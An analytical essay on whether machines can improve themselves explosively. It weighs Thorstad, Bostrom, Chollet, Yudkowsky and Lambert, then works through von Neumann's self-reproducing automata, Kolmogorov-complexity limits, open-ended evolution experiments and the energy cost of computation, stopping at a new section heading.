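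The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a linear rise in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. A player rated 100 points above another scores about 64% against them, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem with scales, but here the problem weakens the sceptic's case. The declining yield of research and the bottlenecks are stronger reasons to expect improvement to slow, because they concern the effort and time that a given improvement takes.

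### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single data point. It also comes from the very early history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater design ability.

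The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed case in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement). An intelligence explosion follows if optimisation power is high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough.

Thorstad examines Bostrom's five suggestions for why recalcitrance might stay low:

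- Engineers could quickly improve the first emulation of a human brain.
- A machine could absorb far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress.
- It could run on more or faster hardware.
- A single software insight could produce superintelligence.
- Machines could cross a threshold of general reasoning beyond which they improve themselves.

He finds the first three plausible but too small to produce an explosion. People already have the Library of Congress, for example, and its benefits have been limited. He says the other two restate the hope without evidence.

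Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He reasoned that if a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since researchers had to work much harder for each doubling of hardware, and that hardware is not intelligence. This seems to me his most damaging criticism, because the assumption turns Bostrom's exponential growth into singular growth. The criticism removes the evidence for the assumption but doesn't show that recalcitrance must rise in future.

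### The complexity brake, and intelligence outside the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that learning more about some problems makes them harder, an effect they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find in it. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of their article, Allen thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. He judged a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, the date Kurzweil had given for the singularity. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which Allen and Greaves wrote that a singularity would be "a very long time coming", but they did not call it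 impossible.

The brake may well apply to neuroscience. It has mattered less for AI, because language models now do a great deal of valuable intellectual work and their makers never needed a detailed theory of the brain. But AI systems can also become harder to understand and improve as they grow.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. Exceptionally intelligent people today don't have exceptional power over the world. Chollet said that building an AI takes a civilisation, so no individual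 could do it alone, and neither could an AI trying to build its successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered François Chollet point by point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best example is AlphaGo Zero. Human knowledge of Go had accumulated over many generations, and no person could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the best players. The program did so in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky also argued that differences among people are a poor guide to what is possible, since all human brains have nearly the same design, and that a similar argument from the cleverest chimpanzees would have ruled out rockets. He added that even if a mind needs some experience of its environment, it doesn't necessarily need decades of it.

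Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules are exact and a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. A designer of better minds has to run experiments, some of them slow and expensive, and nobody has a complete set of rules for what makes a mind better. Chollet's argument shows that intelligence depends on things outside the brain, but Yudkowsky's reply shows that this need not make improvement slow. The remaining disagreement is about how much outside experience a designer needs and how quickly it can get it.

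Chollet also appealed to the record of science. He had argued in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, that science progresses linearly even though the number of researchers grows exponentially. In his model, a self-improving AI soon stagnates unless someone gives it exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Both descriptions could be true, because economic output is a different quantity from scientific importance, which, unlike output, has no standard unit.

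### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to building new ones. But he argues that runaway improvement can happen only if models improve themselves without outside help, each round brings larger gains, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects three sources of friction to break all of these conditions.

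Automated research is too narrow. Agents are good at optimising a single number, such as a model's prediction error on test data. But a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert remembers that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

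Adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some researchers can make use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert expects models that manage other models to run into the same problem.

People still decide who gets money and computing power. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but he doubts that any company would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing entirely on their own.

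He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He works on these systems, but this is a forecast, and he does not measure how large the losses are. Some of the friction also comes from human supervision, which might shrink as models improve. His point about narrow goals seems harder to answer, because a model that gets better at the tasks in its training does not automatically get better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

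### Why diminishing returns do not settle the question

The main reply to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even if every improvement is harder than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also triples the amount of research that AI systems do in a month, the next doubling takes only two-thirds as long. If it increases monthly research by only 50%, the next doubling takes a third longer.

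The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argued that rising difficulty would prevent runaway self-improvement. He imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But by the same rule, the team could only have matched its own level, and it built something twice as intelligent. The example must leave out something that helped the team, such as time or accumulated knowledge, which the AI could also use.

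Whether research grows faster than difficulty is an empirical question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which favours acceleration in its model. The comparison measures effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growth in computing power per researcher. *Rebooting the singularity*, an academic defence of the singularity hypothesis, also combines evidence from machine learning with a growth model, and concludes that the hypothesis still demands serious attention.

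Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to demand strong evidence for a singularity, not as proof that one is impossible. Many models that predict an explosion also include diminishing returns. I think he is right that the philosophical arguments don't provide such strong evidence. But evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can't show that progress will slow without evidence about how fast research effort will grow.

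### Growth without a runaway

A middle view between an intelligence explosion and stagnation is that novelty and complexity could keep growing without limit, but never explosively. This is mathematically consistent. In the random walk with a wall, the mean level eventually passes any number, but takes about 16,000 steps to reach 100 and about 1.6 million to reach 1,000. Zhu and Van Roy's definition of open-ended learning likewise requires only growth in proportion to time.

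Self-improvement is compatible with this view. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but he expects improving one part of a system will usually make another the bottleneck.

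The middle view claims less than an explosion does, so it is easier to satisfy, but it still requires that growth never reach a ceiling. It is also hard to test over a few years, because the early part of a levelling curve can look exponential. Its supporters disagree with Good's followers on some of the points below and with Gould on others:

1. Whether a machine can build something more complex than itself. Every version of the optimistic case assumes that it can.
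2. How long a finite physical system can keep producing something new.
3. Whether natural evolution pushes towards complexity and minds, or only wanders into them, as Gould thought.
4. Whether any artificial world has shown growth in complexity that does not level off.
5. Whether a system can give a true account of itself and its origin, and whether a designer needs one.
6. Whether a system can design a successor that is better at designing, and not only better at the tasks its makers can measure.
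7. Whether the research effort that each improvement makes possible grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

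## Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

Organisms have had descendants far more complicated than themselves. Good's argument and its successors all need a machine to build something more complex than itself, and in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann saw a reason to doubt that any machine could. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. Quotewise's *John von Neumann* reproduces a passage in which he generalised the point, arguing that a machine that can make another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for building it. The maker therefore seems to need everything in the product and more, so complication should be "degenerative" and fall with each generation.

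### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann gave his answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after his death for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). As Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, explains it, the design has three machines and a description:

- The constructor, A, can read a description of any machine X, written Φ(X), and build X from a supply of parts.
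- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, operates A and B in the right order.
- The description, Φ(A+B+C), covers all three machines but not itself.

Reproduction begins when C has B copy the description. C then gives the description to A, which builds a new A, B and C. Finally, C attaches the copy to the new machines and switches them on. The result is a complete duplicate that can reproduce in the same way.

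The design both interprets the description and copies it, because interpretation alone would leave the offspring without a description and so unable to reproduce. Adding a description of the description wouldn't help, since that one would need a description too, and so on without end. Copying avoids this regress because B can duplicate symbols without any information about their meaning. Cells also separate the two tasks. Ribosomes translate genetic information into proteins, and other enzymes copy the DNA. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp point out in *Who Needs Genomes?* that von Neumann formulated his model in 1948, about five years before Watson and Crick identified the double helix.

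Now add a part F that plays no role in reproduction, such as a calculator. If the description becomes Φ(A+B+C+F), the same cycle produces a machine that reproduces both itself and F. Suppose an error then changes the description of F into a description of F′ before the machine reproduces:

$$(A+B+C+F)+\Phi(A+B+C+F') \;\rightarrow\; (A+B+C+F')+\Phi(A+B+C+F')$$

The offspring has F′, and so will its own offspring. If F′ is more complex than F, the machine has built something with a more complex body than its own. A change to F but not to the description would disappear in the next generation, much as a child doesn't inherit a parent's scar.

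This removes the puzzle while keeping von Neumann's premise that the parent contains a complete description of its offspring. The description is on a tape, which can grow while the constructor stays the same. Suppose A, B and C take 10,000 symbols to describe and F takes 1,000. Ten mutations that each add 1,000 symbols to F would nearly double the description, from 11,000 symbols to 21,000, and the old constructor could still build the result. An ordinary machine tool can't do this because its shape limits what it makes. But the design doesn't explain where useful additions to the tape would come from.

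Von Neumann also worked out the design in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state by the same fixed rule, based on their neighbours' states. Each cell had 29 possible states. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, give an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the whole self-replicator.

### Self-copying was not the main problem

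McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann wanted to know how machines could construct more complex machines in a general and open-ended way. Many later researchers took self-copying to be his achievement and looked for smaller machines that could do it, which McMullin considers a different problem. Von Neumann himself had noted that growing crystals reproduce in a naive sense, though people don't consider this an achievement.

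Attempts to define "non-trivial" self-reproduction support this reading. Burks proposed in 1970 that a self-reproducing machine must also be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In 1973 Gabor Herman met that requirement with a pattern that combined a universal computer with crystal-like copying, in cells simpler than von Neumann's. In 1984 Christopher Langton proposed instead that the machine must both copy and decode a description. His example, a loop of 86 cells, does both, but it still looks trivial to McMullin.

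Von Neumann suggested also requiring the ability to pass on mutations. McMullin turns this into a test: a solution must provide a class of self-reproducing machines that spans a wide range of complexity, with a path of mutations connecting simple members to complex ones. The design with an added part F passes, since F can vary almost without limit while A, B and C keep working. But mutations can also lead from complex machines back to simple ones, and natural selection might favour the simpler ones at every step, as it often does in parasites. The design therefore shows that growth in complexity is possible, but not that it is likely.

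Von Neumann thought that only parts such as F could usefully vary, and that any mutation in the description of the constructor would produce sterile offspring. McMullin and colleagues disagree. They expect most such mutations to be fatal, but think a few might leave a constructor that reads descriptions differently and still reproduces. They tested this in Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs. Their ancestor program built its offspring by translating a stored description through a lookup table, and the description included the table itself. Some descendants with altered tables reproduced faithfully. When the experimenters put such a descendant's description into the ancestor's body, the ancestor could not rebuild the descendant, which confirmed that the code had changed.

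The code determines which machines are one mutation apart, so a lineage stuck at one level of complexity might be able to evolve past it if the code changes. But the experiment was preliminary, and McMullin and colleagues did not expect changes in such a simple code to open up significant new possibilities.

### A world that can compute may still not support replicators

Von Neumann's machine can both replicate itself and carry out any computation, but Cotler and colleagues prove that a world can support universal computers without supporting self-replicators. They constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which moving heads read and write on a tape, as in a Turing machine. Each head marks the cells it leaves with an arrow. A head halts if it reaches a cell that another head has marked or comes too close to another head. A single head can still compute anything a computer can, but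 heads can never exchange information, and they show that no active pattern can multiply without limit.

A quine, a program that prints its own code, copies only its text and not the machine that runs it, so it isn't a counterexample. Likewise, a head in the automaton can copy a stretch of tape but can't make or recruit another head.

Cotler and colleagues also prove that an automaton can support universal self-replicators if it has a stronger kind of universality, meaning that it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, with neighbouring regions still simulating neighbouring regions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their test for replication is only a minimum requirement, and some familiar cases remain open. One is Rule 110, a very simple automaton that can perform any computation, which they conjecture supports self-replicators.

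The result shows that building is a separate ability from computing, and that a world's laws determine whether its machines can build. Our world's laws allow it, since cells replicate, but the designer of an artificial world has to choose laws that allow it.

### Ashby's answer to the designer objection

In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, argued that it can. He was addressing an objection closely related to the worry about complexity, that a machine can never be better than its designer because it does only what it was built to do. The machine can draw its moves from a random source, play games, and keep the ways of playing that lead to wins. Its designer has to supply the rules and a test for winning, but doesn't need to know how to play well.

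*Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, includes an editor's summary of this argument, in which the machine's true designer is the combination of the person who built it and the environment that sent it information. AlphaGo Zero is a modern example.

Ashby's later essay in the same chapter, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, explains how a small amount of selection can control a much larger amount. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice. A secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory makes a 15.6-bit choice. In the same way, a designer can choose a goal from a short list and leave a machine to search a vast set of possibilities for something that meets it. Ashby compared this to a stoker moving a whole factory's machinery by shovelling coal.

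Ashby thought that producing possibilities was the easy part. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols. With 50 signs to choose from, about one random string of that length in 2⁷³ matches it. Ashby calculated that if people read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a code, every cubic centimetre of air would emit the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The air would also emit every false equation of the same length, so its output is useless for mathematics without a way to select the true ones.

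Ashby had built a small device on this principle, called the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and about 300,000 settings that came from a table of random numbers. It kept changing its settings until all four needles stayed at the centre. Ashby had specified the goal but had not foreseen which settings would achieve it. This is a real but modest case of a machine finding what its designer did not know, because it chose from a list that someone had already supplied.

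### How much information a closed program can add

There is still a strict mathematical limit, and it applies to any deterministic program that runs without input. Let $p$ be the program, including its starting state, and let $M_t$ be the state it reaches after $t$ steps. Then

$$K(M_t) \le K(p) + K(t) + c$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The proof takes one line: to describe the state, write down the program and the number $t$, and add the instruction "run this program for this many steps and print the result". The constant $c$ is the length of that instruction. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give a version with a separate term for the environment.

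Suppose a 1,000-bit program runs for a million steps. The number one million takes 20 bits to write in binary, or about 29 in a standard code that also marks where the number ends. The final state therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 1,029 bits plus the constant, even if it fills a billion memory cells with intricate patterns. Running the program for longer raises this limit very little. Encoding the number of steps takes about 40 bits for a billion steps, and about 69 bits for one step every second since life began, roughly four billion years ago.

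A successor is usually only part of the final state, and a part can be more complex than the whole. For example, a very short program can print every string of a million bits in order. The complete output is simple, but most of the strings in it can't be described in much less than a million bits. The extra information is in the choice of string, which takes about a million bits to specify. In a simulated world of a billion cells, though, about 80 bits are enough to specify the position and length of a stretch of cells. Any successor that a 1,000-bit program builds there within a million steps therefore has a complexity of at most about 1,110 bits, plus constants.

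If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, a closed deterministic program can build something more complex than itself, but only slowly. The allowance for the running time $t$ has no upper limit, and the program that prints every string in order shows that a system can keep producing outputs more complex than any it produced before. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues accept that this program meets a weak definition of open-ended evolution, and regard this as a reason to look for a stronger one.

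### Ways round the limit

Random input is the simplest way for a machine to build something more complex than itself. Each coin flip can add one bit of complexity, so a program that receives a million flips can reach states about a million bits more complex than its starting state. Copying errors supply this randomness in organisms. Many computer simulations of evolution instead use a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a short seed into numbers that look random. A 64-bit seed adds only about 64 bits of complexity, however many mutations the simulation makes.

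But random scratches are enough to give a machine a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a clean one. Information from the environment is more useful. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call a system adapted if a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. In their example, an organism has to find food on a grid. If the grid has about a million squares, it takes about 20 bits to specify the food's position. Mutation can supply candidate positions at random, and organisms with the wrong ones starve. The survivors' genes then contain 20 bits about the world that their ancestors' genes did not. The limit still holds for organisms and environment taken together, but it does not prevent the organisms from gaining information.

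The limit also matters less under other measures of complexity. Logical depth depends on running time, so a short program that computes digits of pi for long enough can probably produce something much deeper than itself without any new information. Perfect play in Go has low Kolmogorov complexity because the rules are short and a short program could in principle find it by trying every possible game, but that program would take far too long to run. The skill AlphaGo Zero gained from its games was valuable even though it came mostly from a long computation rather than new information.

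Functional information can rise in a closed program too. If a lock required a million zeros instead of four, the string that opens it would have about 3.3 million bits of functional information, yet a one-line program could print it. People who ask whether a machine can design a better machine usually care about function. The limit on Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't prevent a machine from building a better successor, although it does rule out getting unlimited new facts about the world from computation alone.

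### Open-ended growth and undecidability

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues ask what a program would need for strong open-ended evolution, their term for growing more complex without repeatedly falling back. The program that prints every string fails, because after a complicated string it soon prints a simple one or noise. They use three measures that give noise a low score. One is sophistication, which splits the shortest description of an object into a structured part and a random part and counts only the structured part.

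Their main theorem concerns systems that become adapted to a changing environment again and again. If such a system shows strong open-ended evolution on these measures, then no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose some algorithm could list them. It would then turn a number $i$ into the time of the $i$-th adaptation.
2. That algorithm has a fixed length, so each time has a short description that consists of the algorithm plus $i$.
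3. For infinitely many values of $i$, the number $i$ is itself patternless. All the structure in the description is then in the algorithm, which never grows.
4. The sophistication of the adapted states therefore keeps falling back to a level that hardly rises, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of $i$. When $i$ is around a billion, that double logarithm is only about 5.
5. A system that keeps falling back in this way does not show strong open-ended evolution, so the algorithm cannot exist.

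A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case of it correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Finding the adapted states of a strongly open-ended system is undecidable, even for someone who knows its rules, starting state and environment exactly. A partial method doesn't help much, since any algorithm can identify only a finite number of these states.

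This rules out a general method for predicting the successes of open-ended growth, but not the growth itself. Undecidability is necessary for such growth but not sufficient, and many undecidable systems do nothing interesting. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states, which no finite machine has. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the theorem extends to every adequate measure of complexity, but they have not proved it for Bennett's logical depth, and they acknowledge that Bennett's procedure for generating deep strings seems to conflict with the conjecture. Logical depth, the measure that computation most naturally increases, may therefore be an exception.

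### Chaitin's evolving programs

Their example of strong open-ended evolution comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who wanted to prove that Darwinian evolution can be creative. In his project, metabiology, the organisms are computer programs, and in one version the goal is to name the largest number possible. No fixed method can do this for every program length, because finding the largest number that a program of $n$ bits can name would require solving the halting problem.

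Chaitin's model has one organism at a time. A mutation is itself a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. The model picks mutations at random, favouring short ones, and the mutant replaces the organism only if it does better. Because a mutation can be any program, one step can rewrite the whole organism instead of changing a single symbol.

He proved that this process comes fairly close to the speed of an intelligent designer, with the number of trials growing roughly with the square of the problem's size. A 100-bit problem would take roughly 10,000 trials, while a search through every 100-bit string would take about 10³⁰. The proof shows that random variation and selection can accumulate unlimited mathematical creativity.

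In Chaitin's model, testing whether a mutant is better requires knowing whether it will ever finish running, which no algorithm can decide in general. The model assumes that the answer is available. Each answer is information that no program could have computed for itself, so the model avoids the limit on closed programs by using a source of information that doesn't exist in nature.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues defend the comparison with biology by describing the biosphere as a huge parallel computer that keeps approximating solutions to the problem of survival. Extinction shows that a species has failed, but nothing guarantees that a living species will last, just as a program that is still running may or may not stop. The analogy is fair for unpredictability, but it doesn't extend to the speed of Chaitin's process, which depends on getting the right answer every time.

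### How fast useful complexity can grow

No principle prevents a machine from building something more complex than itself. Von Neumann's design shows how the construction can work, and random events and the environment can supply the additional information. The open question is how quickly the useful part of that complexity can grow.

A calculation in Ashby's essay explains most clearly why the answer varies so much. Suppose a design has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible settings. If only complete designs can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try, and testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A machine that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which would take a little over a day at one a second.

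Real problems fall somewhere between these extremes. If the components came in 200 groups of five, and a tester had to get each group right as a whole, the search would take about two trillion tests. That is some 63,000 years at one test a second, or 23 days at a million a second. A faster machine can therefore make a search in this middle range practical, though it would barely help at Ashby's worst extreme.

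Ashby listed several things that shorten a search. A designer can test a model instead of the real thing, as the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier did when they located Neptune with pencil and paper. Knowledge of similar problems rules out whole groups of possibilities. A search is also shorter when small changes to a design have small effects, because a tester can then improve the design step by step. Ashby's example was aircraft, where this works well until the design nears a critical speed and the airflow changes abruptly.

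The choice of building blocks also matters. Rocha describes a trade-off between how precisely a description controls its product and how well the product survives random changes. Most computer code is precise, and a single wrong symbol can stop a program from working. Genes don't have to specify everything a protein does, because a chain of amino acids folds and reacts by itself. Many mutations therefore leave the organism alive. Such a system can change without destroying itself, but it can reach fewer designs.

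None of this establishes how fast complexity would grow for any particular kind of machine. McMullin and colleagues noted that researchers had many examples of evolving systems whose complexity stops growing and only one, life on Earth, where growth appears open-ended. For a machine that designs minds, the speed of growth would depend heavily on whether it can improve the parts of a mind separately or has to get many of them right at once.

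## How long can a finite physical system keep producing something new?

Every real machine has a finite number of parts, which can be arranged in only so many ways. Once it has gone through all of them, it can't evolve into anything new. How much this limit matters depends on how long the machine takes to reach it and whether it can add more parts.

### Why a closed system must repeat itself

A system of $n$ parts, each either on or off, has $2^n$ possible states. If it follows a fixed deterministic rule and receives nothing from outside, each state determines the next. After $2^n$ steps the system has passed through $2^n+1$ states, counting the starting one, so at least one state has occurred twice. From then on, the system repeats whatever it did between those two occurrences.

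Suppose three lamps can each be on (1) or off (0). At each step the second lamp copies the first, the third copies the second, and the first takes the opposite of the third. Starting from 000, the lamps go through 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001, and return to 000 after six steps. The other two states, 010 and 101, alternate with each other. Three lamps have only eight possible states, so under any rule they must repeat a state within eight steps.

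The maximum time before a repeat grows very quickly with the number of parts. A system of 100 parts that takes a billion steps a second could run for about 40 trillion years without repeating, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. But most rules fall far short of the maximum. If a rule assigned every state a successor at random, the number of steps before the first repeat would typically be about the square root of the number of states. For 100 parts at the same speed, that is about 16 days.

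This limit is on how long a closed system can keep reaching new states. It is separate from the limit on Kolmogorov complexity, which restricts how complex those states can become. Noise or outside input can break the cycle, but neither adds possible states. Three lamps that switch on and off at random still have only eight settings, although they can go through them in endlessly different orders.

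### A test for outlasting the limit

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) turned the repetition argument into a test. They divide a system into an "organism" and its environment. The organism's evolution is unbounded if its sequence of states or rules takes longer to repeat than is possible for an isolated system of the same size. It is innovative if no isolated system with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states.

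Suppose an outside signal sometimes makes the three lamps hold their settings for one step. They might then go from 110 to 111 one time and stay at 110 another time. No fixed rule allows both, so the path is innovative. If the signal is irregular enough to keep the sequence from starting to repeat within eight steps, the path is also unbounded. Adams and colleagues require both conditions, since a strip of a larger system with one fixed rule might avoid repetition only because its neighbours keep disturbing it.

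They tested the idea on rings of three to seven cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns and a rule gives an output for each, so there are 256 possible rules. An ordinary cellular automaton keeps one rule throughout, but Adams and colleagues let the organism's rule change in one of three ways:

- State-dependent: the program checks how common each pattern is in the organism and in the environment. If a pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment, the rule's output for that pattern flips.
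- Environment-driven: the organism's rule is a copy of the environment's eight cells, whatever the organism itself is doing.
- Random: each of the eight outputs has an even chance of flipping at every step.

The table shows the share of sampled runs that met both conditions.

| Cells in organism | Fixed rule | State-dependent, equal environment | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Random |
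|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02% | 28.14% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41% | 8.64% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06% | 5.34% | 0.7% | 0.0005% |

Environment-driven rules did best in the smallest organisms but declined steeply in larger ones. At eight cells, neither they nor random rules produced any successes. State-dependent rules declined less, and a larger environment produced more successes without changing how the organism updated its rule. Adams and colleagues conclude that only the state-dependent mechanism scales.

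That conclusion rests on a small range of sizes, and the state-dependent share also fell as the organism grew in the wider environment. The innovation condition excluded very little, since more than 99% of the environment-driven and random runs met it. The limit for an isolated system is also easy to exceed, because it leaves out the organism's rule. A seven-cell organism has 128 states but 32,768 combinations of state and rule. The organism never shows more than 128 different states, however long it runs, so the test detects new orderings of old states.

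### Rules that depend on the state

Adams and colleagues were interested in state-dependent rules because many researchers regard them as a hallmark of life. *Life is physics* (Goldenfeld and Woese, 2010) argues for this view by contrasting biology with most of physics, where the laws of change are separate from the thing that changes. The equations for flowing water, for example, are the same whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. In biology, a genome helps determine how an organism responds to its surroundings, while selection and gene transfer alter the genome. The rules therefore change with the system, as if a computer's program and its data were the same thing.

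Goldenfeld and Woese regard this self-reference as the central feature of evolution, and they criticise models that fix the genome's length or the list of available strategies in advance. But they concede that the self-reference would disappear from a description of atoms alone, because atoms follow the same laws throughout.

State-dependent rules can postpone repetition but can't prevent it, because a changing rule can be counted as part of the system's state. The enlarged system then has a fixed rule and more states, but still a finite number of them. In the seven-cell experiment with an environment of equal size, the organism, its rule and the environment have about 4.2 million possible combinations, so every run must repeat within that many steps.

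Organisms can also add parts. Adding 1,000 letters of DNA multiplies the number of possible genomes by about $10^{602}$. Goldenfeld and Woese report that in simple models, complexity grew without limit only when the genetic operations favoured no particular level of complexity. Gene duplication is one such operation. A program with a fixed memory can't keep adding parts. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) describes getting a bounded deterministic program to keep finding new rules as an unsolved challenge.

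### Random Boolean networks

A random Boolean network is a set of on-off switches with random connections. Each switch's next setting depends on some of the others, according to a random table. Biologists use these networks as rough models of genes that turn one another on and off. With fixed tables and no noise, every network ends in a cycle. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, from December 2025, examines which changes to the rules keep a network from settling into a cycle.

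For each of a range of average numbers of connections, from 1.1 to 4.5 per switch, the researchers generated 1,000 networks of 100 switches and ran them for a million steps. They scored each run by

$$\Omega(T)=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_j d_j k_j$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $k_j$ is the length of the $j$-th cycle that the network enters, and $d_j$ is the time it spends there. A million steps in a single ten-state cycle score 0.00001. A network that jumps to a new random state at every step scores even less, because it never stays anywhere.

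In networks whose switches all updated together, occasionally replacing the whole set of tables worked best at low and medium connectivity. At high connectivity, the best mechanism was a "modal" one, in which some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of a chosen group of other switches are on. In less uniform networks with randomly timed updates, replacing the tables scored close to zero, while the modal mechanism still did best at high connectivity. Unmodified networks and networks whose table entries flipped at random scored poorly in both settings. Adams and colleagues also found that random rule changes did badly in larger systems.

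But the score is a weak measure of novelty, because a network that spends the whole run in one cycle of 1,000 states scores the same as one that divides the run among a hundred such cycles. For each mechanism, the researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest overall score, and their models of real gene networks scored close to the minimum. They acknowledge that their set-up fixes the possible states in advance, and that the score can't exceed $2^N/T$ for $N$ switches and a run of length $T$, so it must approach zero as the run gets longer.

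The connection with undecidability is also loose, because the theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues doesn't apply to systems with finitely many states. With enough time, someone could settle any question about a finite deterministic network by running it until it repeats a state.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Real systems can add parts for as long as they can obtain matter and energy, so their ultimate limits are physical. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_B T\ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives this minimum as about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature and reports that today's computers use a billion times more. At that temperature, one watt can therefore power at most about $3.4\times10^{20}$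 erasures a second.

This limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle carry out any computation in steps that lose no information. But a finite memory that keeps taking in new information must eventually erase some of the old, so an evolving system of fixed size needs a continuing supply of energy.

Conventional chips will probably reach an efficiency ceiling well before the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy that chips need to switch transistors, charge wires and make up for leaking current. They estimated a maximum of about $4.7\times10^{15}$ simple operations per joule, some 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. The efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would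 reach the maximum in about 21 years. A tenfold error in the estimate would change that by only nine years. The estimate doesn't cover reversible designs, which recover much of the energy that ordinary chips lose.

It is uncertain whether practical memory can ever reach Landauer's limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements in which silicon memory cells did not reach it, even when erasure took effectively unlimited time. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) calculates that the best possible erasure in another common type of memory would come close. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) instead concludes that conventional circuits are far from the limit, largely because discharging the capacitors that hold a bit produces heat.

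### What one kilogram of matter could compute

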